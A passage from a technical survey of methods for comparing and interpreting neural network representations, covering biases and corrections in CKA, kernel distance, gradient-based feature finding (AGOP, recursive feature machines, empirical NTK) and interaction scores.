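Neuroscientists use a close relative of CKA called representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain areas. RSA builds a table of dissimilarities between inputs for each system and correlates the two tables. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes a common form that takes the rank correlation of the entries above the diagonal. If the dissimilarities are squared Euclidean distances $D$, then $-\tfrac12 HDH = HKH$, so centring the distance tables gives the centred Gram matrices. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses this equivalence to extend its CKA results to centred RSA.

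### The score when nothing is shared

Unrelated representations can have a CKA as high as 0.8. Suppose both networks have $d$ units, and all activations are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of $K$ is the squared length of an activation vector, which is about $d$. The off-diagonal entries are dot products of unrelated vectors, with mean 0 and variance $d$. The same holds for $L$.

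In the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products are as often positive as negative and roughly cancel. The $n$ diagonal products are all about $d^2$, so the numerator is about $nd^2$. In the denominator, the diagonal contributes $nd^2$ and the roughly $n^2$ off-diagonal entries contribute $n^2 d$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2 d} = \frac{d}{n+d} .$$

With 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, the score is 0.80, even though the networks are unrelated. The whole score comes from the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a version for unequal widths that reduces to $d/(n+d+1)$ when the widths are equal.

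A Gaussian kernel doesn't help. With the bandwidth set to the median distance, a similar calculation gives about 0.87 for the same numbers of units and inputs.

Another way to compare representations is to find each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks and count how many they share. If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour from the first network has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of also being a neighbour in the second, where $n$ is the number of inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and emphasise that the chance does not depend on the width of the network.

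| Inputs | Linear CKA by chance, 768 units | Linear CKA by chance, 4096 units | Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

With a fixed set of inputs, wider networks have higher CKA even if they are no more alike. This matters for the dispute over whether large models converge on the same representation. Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by shuffling the inputs of one network. Neighbour overlap depends on the choice of $k$ and is noisy in small samples.

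Real activations have unequal variances, which lowers the chance level. The relevant quantity is then the effective dimension

$$m = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the true variances along the principal components. It equals $d$ if all the variances are equal and 1 if a single component has all the variance. Repeating the calculation with unequal variances gives

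$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{m_X}{n+m_X} \cdot \frac{m_Y}{n+m_Y}} .$$

In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, where one component holds about 93% of the variance, $m$ is less than 1.2 and the chance level with 1,000 independent inputs is about 0.001. But two networks that agreed only on that component would still have a CKA above 0.99.

### Noise can raise the score

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found that the chance level affected their comparison of text and image representations. They prompted the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 captions and averaged its final-layer activations over the tokens it generated. They compared these averages with the image model DINOv2's representations of the corresponding pictures. Adding random noise to the text vectors raised uncorrected CKA, although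 the noise contained no information about the pictures.

CKA may have risen because noise that is equally strong in every direction raises the effective dimension of the text vectors, which raises the chance level according to the formula for unequal variances. If the image vectors had an effective dimension of 100, replacing the text vectors with pure noise could still give a CKA of up to 0.30. Noise can therefore increase the score when the original agreement is weak. The corrected version of CKA, which Wang and colleagues used for their main results, did not rise.

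### Correcting for a limited number of inputs

Since the inflation comes from the diagonal, the standard correction removes it. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. An unbiased estimate of HSIC, meaning one that is right on average over random samples of inputs, is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)} \left[ \mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde L \mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\, \mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf 1 \right].$$

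The last two terms do the centring without reintroducing the diagonal. Using this estimate for all three HSIC terms gives debiased CKA, which ranges from $-1$ to $1$.

Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 units. Their formula predicts that ordinary CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. In the test, ordinary CKA did rise with the number of units, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

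There are three ways to divide the four sentences into two pairs: by length, by language, or with the long French and short English sentences against the other two. Ordinary CKA between the layer and these divisions is 0.89, 0.20 and 0 respectively, an average of 0.36. Debiased CKA is 0.98, −0.31 and −0.67, which average to zero as they should. But the score for language is now negative, although a linear probe can predict the language from the layer without error. The correction removes the chance level, but CKA still mostly reflects the components with the most variance.

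### Correcting for a limited number of units

A second bias arises when the analyst observes only some of the units. This is unavoidable in brain recordings, and it also happens when researchers save memory by storing a subset of a network's activations. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that debiased CKA is then too low. With $q_X$ and $q_Y$ sampled units, it is approximately the true value multiplied by

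$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{m_X - 1}{q_X}\right)\left(1 + \frac{m_Y - 1}{q_Y}\right)}} .$$

If both representations have an effective dimension of 300 and the analyst samples 200 units from each, this factor is 0.40, so two populations of units with identical geometry would score 0.40 instead of 1.

This bias has a similar cause to the first. The terms $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)$ and $\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)$ in the denominator include comparisons of each sampled unit with itself, which make them too large. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves those comparisons out. It recovered a score close to 1 in simulations where ordinary and debiased CKA were much too low, although a small bias remains because CKA involves a ratio and a square root.

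An analyst who records every unit of a network and wants to know only about those units does not need this second correction. Whether the analyst is describing the recorded units or estimating a larger population can determine whether a score is too high or too low. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) considers the same two clouds of independent random activations as above, but treats the units as samples from two larger populations. In both populations, every input is equally unlike every other, so the geometry is identical and the true CKA is 1. The formula still gives 0.80 for 4096 units and 1,000 inputs, which is too low as an estimate for the populations but far too high as a description of the recorded units, which have nothing in common.

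### A distance with an unbiased estimate

Xiong and colleagues also proved that no correction can make CKA exactly right on average in every case when the units are a sample. Their proof uses a simple family of examples. Every unit in the first population responds to the input with the same curve. In the second population, a unit follows that curve with probability $p$ and an unrelated curve otherwise. The true CKA works out to

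$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{2p^2 - 2p + 1}} .$$

Suppose an analyst samples $q$ units from the second population. All the information about $p$ is in how many of them follow the first curve. The probability of each count is a polynomial in $p$, so the expected value of any estimate is also a polynomial in $p$. The formula for CKA is not a polynomial, so no estimate can be unbiased over any range of $p$. The proof doesn't imply that the remaining bias is large, and it doesn't cover the case where the analyst has all the units and samples only the inputs.

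A distance avoids this difficulty. Xiong and colleagues study the squared centred kernel distance,

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathrm{HSIC}(K,K) + \mathrm{HSIC}(L,L) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L),$$

where each kernel is an average over units, and HSIC stands for its true value with unlimited inputs and units. Each of the three terms has an unbiased estimate, and adding and subtracting unbiased estimates gives another one. In the example above, $\mathrm{CKD}^2 = 2(1-p)^2$, which is a polynomial.

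They also bound the variance of the estimate. With $n$ inputs and $q_X$ and $q_Y$ sampled units,

$$\mathrm{Var} \le C\left[\mathrm{CKD}^2\, \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2\right], \qquad \varepsilon = \frac1n + \frac1{q_X} + \frac1{q_Y} .$$

The constant $C$ depends on the fourth moments of the activations, so it is larger if extreme values are common. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units from each network, $\varepsilon$ is 0.003. Using a hundred times as many inputs only reduces it to 0.002, while using ten times as many of both inputs and units reduces it to 0.0003. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and units roughly equal when both are hard to collect. The bound also shrinks faster for similar representations, because its first term is zero when the distance is zero.

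The number of dimensions of the input space, such as the number of ways in which natural images can vary, does not appear in $\varepsilon$. The distance is an average over small groups of randomly chosen inputs, and the error of an average depends on how much its terms vary and how many independent samples there are. Dimension can affect the result only through $C$, which stays bounded if, for example, the activations do. Estimating the distance therefore doesn't require learning a unit's response to every possible input, which would take enormous amounts of data in a high-dimensional space. For a response curve with one degree of smoothness, halving the mean squared error takes 64 times as many inputs in 10 dimensions and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ times as many in 100.

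Unlike CKA, the distance depends on scale. Doubling all of a network's activations leaves their CKA with the original activations at 1 but puts the two sets a considerable distance apart. Xiong and colleagues claim only that the distance's errors are easier to predict, not that it is a better measure in general.

### Equivalent networks with a low score

Two networks can contain the same information and still have a low CKA, even with unlimited data. If we multiply unit 2 in the layer from the four-sentence example by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the next layer receives the same input as before, but the linear CKA between the old and new versions of the layer is 0.29. Replacing the original unit 2 with a hundred copies, each with a hundredth of the outgoing weight, gives the same score.

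Yamins and Nayebi (2026) generalise this point in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two layers weakly equivalent if a linear map plus a constant turns one into the other without losing information. Under strong assumptions, including that the task uses every unit's nonlinearity, if two networks are weakly equivalent at two adjacent layers, the individual units in the first of those layers must match, up to order and scale. Even then, CKA and RSA scores can be low, because the networks may have different numbers of copies of each unit or scale them differently. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing these differences before comparing the networks.

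Whether to remove differences in scale depends on the question. Kornblith and colleagues point out that scale affects training, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. Differences in scale may therefore reflect how a network learned, even if the next layer can undo them. A more direct test of whether two layers contain the same linearly readable information is to predict one from the other by regression and check the predictions on held-out inputs.

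Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two representations have a linear CKA close to 1, rotating and uniformly rescaling one brings it close to the other. Closeness is measured relative to total variance, so the networks may still differ in features that account for little of it.

Yamins and Nayebi also predict that, among networks that do well on hard tasks, regression scores should track similarities in behaviour better than CKA or RSA. Bo and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, but many of the networks they compared had random filters and performed poorly. Yamins and Nayebi leave testing only high-performing networks to future work.

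## Kernels that find features through gradients

CKA compares two representations with a single number and does not identify individual features. Two other kernel methods look for individual features in a single network by measuring what an output is sensitive to. The recursive feature machine differentiates a predictor with respect to its input and returns directions in activation space. The empirical neural tangent kernel is computed by differentiating the network's output with respect to its weights, and each of the kernel's eigenvectors assigns a score to every input.

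### The average gradient outer product

Let $f$ be any differentiable function that turns a vector of $d$ numbers into one number. It could be a whole network that takes pixels, or a probe that takes a layer's activations. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate of $x$ increases. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the $d \times d$ matrix

$$M = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

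For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top M v$ is the average squared slope of $f$ along $v$. The top eigenvector is therefore the direction in which small changes to the input affect the output most. It can be computed by running PCA on gradients instead of activations, without subtracting the mean.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, used the AGOP to examine a network that detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 91% accuracy. The diagonal of the matrix has one entry per pixel, and the largest were around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27 points.

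For a linear probe with weights $w$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere and $M = ww^\top$, so the AGOP gives no information beyond the probe's weights. In the four-sentence example, the top eigenvector of the language probe's AGOP is the probe's direction, $(0,1)$.

The AGOP becomes useful when the slope differs between inputs. Take $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, where the $d$ coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The colour of a stone in the Othello example has this form, if one coordinate encodes whose stone it is and the other whose turn it is. A linear probe finds nothing here, because the covariance between $f$ and $x_1$ is $E[x_1^2 x_2] = 0$, and the same holds for every other coordinate. The difference in means is also zero, since $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely and have the same label. But the gradient is $(x_2, x_1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and averaging its outer product gives

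$$M = \begin{pmatrix} E[x_2^2] & E[x_1x_2] & \\ E[x_1x_2] & E[x_1^2] & \\ & & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \\ 0 & 1 & \\ & & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the last 0 stands for all the remaining entries. The AGOP singles out the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Because the two nonzero eigenvalues are equal, though, any two perpendicular directions in that plane are equally good eigenvectors. An analyst who looks only at the top one gets an arbitrary direction.

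The matrix also does not show how the two coordinates combine. The function $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ has the same AGOP as the product $x_1x_2$, although it is a sum of two separate effects with no interaction. The off-diagonal entries do not measure interaction either, since they are 0 for $x_1x_2$, which is pure interaction, and 1 for the sum $x_1 + x_2$, which has none.

A simpler calculation also finds the plane. Multiply each input's outer product by its label and average:

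$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_i x_i^\top .$$

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) uses this label-weighted matrix as the basis for a theory of how networks learn features layer by layer. With balanced labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the matrix is half the difference between the two classes' average outer products. For the label $x_1x_2$, its nonzero eigenvalues are $1$ and $-1$, along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. These show how the coordinates combine, because $x_1x_2$ equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. For a product of three coordinates, the label-weighted matrix is zero and identifies none of them, while the AGOP still picks out all three.

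### The recursive feature machine

An analyst who has only activations and labels doesn't know $f$ and has to estimate it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' recursive feature machine (RFM) fits a kernel predictor, computes its AGOP, and uses the result to improve the kernel. The version that Beaglehole and colleagues apply to language models uses the Laplace kernel

$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\left(-\tfrac1L \sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}\right),$$

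where $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and $M$ determines which directions count towards the distance. The procedure is as follows.

1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
2. Fit a predictor by kernel ridge regression. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, $\hat f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K_M(x, x_i)$, with weights $\alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$. Here $K$ is the matrix of similarities between training examples, and $\lambda$ limits how closely the predictor fits noise in the labels.
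3. Compute the gradient of $\hat f$ at each training example.
4. Replace $M$ with the AGOP of those gradients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times.
6. Take the top eigenvectors of the final $M$ as feature directions.

Using the kernel with a new $M$ is the same as applying the original kernel to $M^{1/2}x$. Each round therefore stretches the activation space along directions that mattered for the last prediction and shrinks it along the others. In the product example with $d = 100$, the two relevant coordinates account for only 2% of the average squared distance between inputs, so at first the kernel mostly compares inputs by their irrelevant coordinates. If the first AGOP is correct, the relevant coordinates account for all the distance in the second round.

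*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) raises the AGOP to a fractional power. Other implementations add a small multiple of the identity so that no direction disappears permanently. The sign of a direction is always arbitrary because $f$ and $-f$ have the same AGOP, so the analyst has to set it by comparing projections with the labels.

### How much data the gradients need

*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proved that the AGOP can find the relevant directions before the predictor is accurate. The paper considered inputs with $d$ random coordinates of $\pm1$ and a label that is a polynomial in a few projections of the input. With $n = d^{p+\delta}$ examples, where $p$ is a whole number and $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the polynomial up to degree $p$. If that part involves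 every relevant direction, the top eigenvectors of the AGOP recover all of them, even though the prediction error remains large.

The theorem also implies that the method can fail when there are too few examples. With between $d$ and $d^2$ examples, the predictor learns only the linear part of the label. That part is zero for a product of two projections, so the gradients contain no information about the projections. Finding such a product takes more than $d^2$ examples, which is 10,000 for $d = 100$ and nearly 17 million for a layer with 4096 units. Beaglehole and colleagues use as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. That may often be enough in practice because real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 4096 directions, but the theorem is not evidence for this.

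Zhu and colleagues' proof also requires the relevant directions to be spread over many coordinates, which excludes $x_1x_2$ itself. In their experiments with $d = 100$, the method worked under broader conditions than the proof covers, and repeating the RFM steps improved the directions and the predictions.

Conversely, a model can predict accurately but have misleading gradients. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives the example of $\tfrac1m \cos(m^2 x_1) + x_2$. This function never differs from $x_2$ by more than $1/m$, but its slope along $x_1$ reaches $m$, so for large $m$ its AGOP points along $x_1$ instead of $x_2$. A probe's test accuracy is therefore not enough to validate the directions an analyst extracts from it.

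### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan and colleagues arrived at the RFM through a conjecture about how networks learn. Suppose a layer receives a vector $h$ and multiplies it by the weight matrix $W$. The matrix $W^\top W$ shows which directions of $h$ the layer amplifies, because the squared length of $Wv$ is $v^\top W^\top W v$. The conjecture, which they called the neural feature ansatz, is that in a trained network

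$$W^\top W \propto M^s ,$$

where $M$ is the AGOP of the network's output with respect to $h$. In other words, each layer amplifies the directions to which the output is most sensitive. The original statement had $s = 1$, and later versions allow other powers. If the ansatz is right, an RFM imitates something that training does to a network.

To test it, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. Large entries dominate this correlation, so the matrices could still differ in weaker directions. The accompanying proofs covered only special cases, such as a single training example, a single step of gradient descent, or random outer layers of unlimited width.

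The ansatz cannot be a consequence of the function that a network computes, because different weights can compute the same function. Let $\sigma$ be ReLU, so that $\sigma(t) - \sigma(-t) = t$. Both of these networks compute $x_1$:

$$\sigma(x_1) - \sigma(-x_1), \qquad \tfrac12\left[\sigma(x_1+x_2) - \sigma(-x_1-x_2) + \sigma(x_1-x_2) - \sigma(x_2-x_1)\right].$$

The two networks have identical AGOPs with respect to the input, with a single nonzero entry for $x_1$. In the first network, $W^\top W$ is also nonzero only in that entry, as the ansatz predicts. In the second, it is 4 times the identity matrix, which weights all inputs equally. The AGOP of a network's input-output function therefore doesn't determine the network's hidden representation.

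Any argument for the ansatz has to rely on which of these solutions training reaches. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case, two-layer ReLU networks that learn a linear function of normally distributed inputs. With four or more hidden units, there are infinitely many perfect solutions like the second one above, and training would never leave one if it started there. But the paper proves that from very small initial weights, ordinary stochastic gradient descent turns every hidden unit to within a small angle of the target direction or its opposite, so the ansatz holds approximately.

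### A theorem in place of the ansatz

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an exact formula for $W^\top W$. It assumes weight decay, a common training technique that adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. For one weight matrix, the quantity that training minimises is then

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i + \frac\lambda2 \|W\|_F^2 ,$$

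where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Let $h_i$ be the layer's input for example $i$ and $g_i$ the gradient of $\ell_i$ with respect to the layer's output $Wh_i$. When training has converged, the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\lambda W + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n g_i h_i^\top = 0 .$$

Now multiply from the left by $W^\top$. By the chain rule, $W^\top g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, $\nabla_h \ell_i$. Rearranging gives the theorem:

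$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^n (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^\top .$$

Unlike the AGOP, which multiplies each gradient of the output by itself, this formula multiplies each gradient of the loss by the activation vector. It has no exponent to tune and holds in any architecture, for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. But it requires weight decay and applies only once the gradient is zero. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained five-layer networks on images, the two sides of the formula were hardly correlated for most of training, but by the end they matched better than the two sides of the ansatz did. Since the theorem follows from convergence alone, a close match confirms that training has converged but doesn't explain how the features arose.

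Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a case where the ansatz fails. The label is $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, and all inputs are $(1,1,0,0)$ except for one in 100,000, which is random. At the common input, the label has no slope along $x_3$ or $x_4$, so the AGOP lies almost entirely in the $x_1$ and $x_2$ directions. The network still has to represent $x_3x_4$ for the rare inputs, and this term needs larger weights because its coefficient is 50 times larger. After training, the cosine similarity with $W^\top W$ was 0.994 for the theorem's formula and below 0.068 for the AGOP. They also proved that for two-layer networks of this type, suitable settings can bring the AGOP's similarity as close to zero as desired, for any exponent.

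The example is artificial, but the same problem can arise in real networks because the AGOP is an average over inputs. A feature that is strongly represented but rarely matters on the chosen dataset therefore has little weight in it. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks store many such rare features.

Despite this, an RFM that uses the theorem's formula instead of the AGOP works about as well. Average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.2% with the formula, 85.1% with the AGOP, and 83.7% for the same kernel without feature learning. Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain the agreement by showing that, for kernels based on dot products, both matrices are sums over the same pairs of training examples and differ only in how they weight each pair. In one arithmetic task, the two sets of weights were nearly proportional.

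### What holds for deep networks

Tansley and colleagues proved the ansatz for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. With two layers, the gradient of the output is the same for every input, and $M = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1$. If the layers are balanced, meaning that $W_2^\top W_2 = W_1 W_1^\top$, then $M = (W_1^\top W_1)^2$, so the ansatz holds exactly with $s = 1/2$. With $L$ layers, the same argument gives $s = 1/L$. Under idealised gradient descent, layers that start balanced stay balanced. With weight decay, any imbalance shrinks exponentially, so the ansatz comes to hold over time from any starting point.

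Tansley and colleagues also showed that the ansatz does not hold for every nonlinear network. The function $\sigma(x_1) + \sigma(x_2)$ needs two ReLU units, one along each axis, so $W^\top W$ has no off-diagonal entries. But if all four combinations of signs are equally likely, both units are active on a quarter of the inputs, and

$$M = \frac14 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every positive power of this matrix has nonzero off-diagonal entries, so no exponent makes the ansatz hold. Adding a third unit along $(1,1)$ with an outgoing weight of zero can make it hold, but such a unit contributes nothing to the output, and weight decay would remove it.

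Both counterexamples are shallow networks. For deep nonlinear networks and ordinary data, the ansatz is an empirical regularity with known exceptions.

### The linear case

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) works out what each step of an RFM does when the predictor is linear, a matrix $F$ with one row per output. After each ridge regression, the algorithm transforms the inputs by $(F^\top F + \epsilon I)^{1/4}$, where $F^\top F$ is the AGOP and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and then fits again.

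Cheng and colleagues assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions and that the labels come from a linear function plus noise. With unlimited data, the first update finds exactly the subspace that the linear function depends on, and later updates only reweight directions within it. For example, with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.04$, the first regression shrinks every direction to 77% of its true strength. By their formula, repeating the steps leaves a direction of strength 1 at 71% but reduces one of strength 0.3 to 44%. The algorithm therefore favours predictors that rely on a few strong directions.

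With $n$ examples, the error in the feature matrix is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. It doesn't build up over the iterations, even though every iteration reuses the same data and each update depends on the errors of the last one. On a billion examples from web text, which violate the assumptions, the error still fell at about the predicted rate as the sample grew.

Cheng and colleagues' result also shows that a linear RFM has little to offer for a single concept. On any dataset, the predictor converges to a matrix that satisfies

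$$F S - E + \lambda F (F^\top F + \epsilon I)^{-1/2} = 0 ,$$

where $S$ is the average outer product of the inputs and $E$ the average product of labels and inputs. If there is only one output, $F$ is a single row $f$, and the last term simplifies to $\lambda f / \sqrt{\|f\|^2 + \epsilon}$. The equation is then that of ordinary ridge regression with a different penalty. Any advantage of an RFM over a well-tuned linear probe for one yes-or-no concept must therefore come from the nonlinear kernel, and Cheng and colleagues leave the nonlinear case open.

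### The empirical neural tangent kernel

An RFM needs labels for a concept that the analyst has chosen. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) doesn't, because it differentiates the network's own outputs. If the network has weights $W_\mu$ and outputs $f_c$, one for each class $c$, the kernel is

$$K_{cc'}(x, x') = \sum_\mu \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial W_\mu}\, \frac{\partial f_{c'}(x')}{\partial W_\mu} .$$

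The empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK) is large when the same small changes to the weights would raise output $c$ on input $x$ and output $c'$ on input $x'$. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) proposes that the kernel's top eigenvectors correspond to features the network has learned.

For $n$ inputs and $C$ classes, the kernel has $n^2C^2$ values. The per-class form keeps only one class, $K_{cc}$, which leaves an $n \times n$ matrix whose eigenvectors have one number per input. The flattened form arranges all the values in one $nC \times nC$ matrix. Either form can also be computed layerwise, by summing over the weights of only one layer.

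The layerwise form makes it easier to see what the kernel measures. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix, and let $g$ be the gradient of one network output with respect to the result. The derivative for the weight in row $j$ and column $k$ is $g_j h_k$, so the layer's contribution to the per-class kernel is

$$(h^\top h')(g^\top g') .$$

The first factor is an entry of the layer's uncentred Gram matrix. The second is high when the rest of the network responds in the same way to changes at both inputs. The eNTK can therefore separate two inputs with similar activations if later layers use those activations differently. For the final layer, $g$ is the same for every input, so the per-class eNTK is the Gram matrix of the last hidden representation, and its eigenvectors contain no more information than uncentred PCA.

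An eigenvector of the eNTK is a list of scores for the inputs, not a direction in activation space. To interpret it, the analyst compares the scores with a known property of the inputs or looks at the inputs with the highest scores. A new input $x$ gets the score $\sum_i \psi_i K(x_i, x)$, where $\psi_i$ is the eigenvector's entry for input $x_i$.

### Computing eigenvectors without storing the kernel

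The obvious way to compute the kernel is to store all the derivatives in a matrix $J$, with one row for each pair of input and class and one column for each weight, and then calculate $K = JJ^\top$. Lin calculates that for 1,000 inputs, 100 classes and 100 million weights, $J$ would take up 40,000 gigabytes. Language models have many more classes, because each possible next token is a class. Gemma-3-270M, the model in Lin's main experiment, has 262,144. With 1,024 inputs, even the flattened kernel would have more than $10^{16}$ entries.

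Lanczos iteration finds the top eigenvectors of a matrix using only its products with vectors. The product $Kv = J(J^\top v)$ can be computed in two steps without storing $J$. First, backpropagation computes $J^\top v$, the gradient of the sum of all the outputs weighted by the entries of $v$, in small batches of inputs. Automatic differentiation then multiplies this vector by $J$, which gives the rate at which each output changes when the weights move in that direction.

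The iteration starts from a random vector $v$ and computes $Kv$, $K^2v$ and so on, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. Repeated multiplication by $K$ amplifies the directions with the largest eigenvalues, so the span of these vectors soon contains good approximations to the top eigenvectors. A small matrix describing how $K$ acts within this span is enough to extract them. Lin uses $2k$ steps to find the top $k$ eigenvectors, so finding the top 25 takes 50 products with $K$. Lin differentiates the 640-unit final hidden layer and converts the result using the output weights, which avoids vectors with an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

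### Why lazy-training theory does not settle the matter

The eNTK comes from a theory that explains exactly what some networks learn. A small step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the output at $x$ by approximately

$$-\eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. (This is the version for one output.) If the weights hardly move during training, $K$ stays constant and the changes add up to a simple formula. Starting from an output of zero, the network ends up as the kernel regression predictor $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\kappa$, each step multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\kappa$, so the network learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. Researchers call this regime lazy training. It occurs in very wide networks with suitably scaled initial weights.

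Lin emphasises that the networks in the experiments are not in the lazy regime. Their weights move a long way during training, and the final kernel differs from the one that governed the earlier steps. Even if the networks were perfectly lazy, that would not support the claim about features. In the lazy limit, the kernel depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the inputs, but not on the labels. Its top eigenvectors are the patterns that the network could learn fastest, whether or not the task requires them. In one of Lin's small networks, some of the top eigenvectors matched the expected features before any training.

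The theory also describes the network's outputs and does not predict which intermediate properties the hidden layers represent. Lin calls the link between eigenvectors and features a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture" and tests it on small networks whose features are already known and on grammatical properties in a language model.

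## How interactions between features are defined and computed

The AGOP can find two features that matter only in combination, but it doesn't measure how much of the output is due to the combination. Interaction scores measure this by comparing the network's outputs when the features are present and when they are absent.

Suppose a network outputs 0 when neither of two features is present, 1 when either is present alone, and 4 when both are. Each feature adds 1 on its own, so two separate effects would bring the output to 2. The interaction is the rest:

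$$4 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 2 .$$

If we take the square root of every output, the four values become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. Whether an interaction exists, and how large it is, therefore depends on the output scale. For a classifier, the analyst can choose between the probability $p$ and the log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If the log-odds start at −4 and each feature adds 2, there is no interaction in the log-odds, but the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which gives an interaction of 0.28. Other interactions remain under every increasing change of scale. With outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, for example, removing the interaction would require giving 0 and 1 the same value.

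The measured interaction also depends on how absence is defined. Let the output be $(a+b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the features are present. If absence means 0, the outputs with neither feature, only $a$, only $b$, and both are 0, 1, 1 and 4, and the interaction is 2. If the analyst replaces a missing feature with its average value, say ½, the outputs are 1, 2.25, 2.25 and 4, and the interaction falls to 0.5. If absence means −1, the outputs are 4, 0, 0 and 4, so the interaction is 8 and each feature on its own lowers the output by 4.

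Most research measures interactions between input variables, because an image patch or a word is easy to hide. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) follow the usual practice of replacing a hidden patch with its average value over the dataset and a hidden word with a special mask token. They acknowledge that these replacements can bias the result. The same formulas apply to features or to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, as long as the analyst can switch them on and off in the activations.

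### More than two input variables

Let $N$ be a set of $n$ input variables and $v(T)$ the output when only those in $T$ are present. The Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, who studied cooperative games in the 1950s, extends the calculation to any subset $S$:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T) .$$

For two variables, this is the formula from the example. For three, the dividend is the output with all three present, minus the outputs for the three pairs, plus the outputs for the three single variables, minus the output with none. If the output is $(a+b+c)^2$, each variable has a dividend of 1, each pair has 2, and the triple has $9 - 12 + 3 - 0 = 0$. The order of the interaction is the number of variables in $S$.

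The dividends add up to the output for every choice of present variables:

$$v(U) = \sum_{S \subseteq U} I(S) .$$

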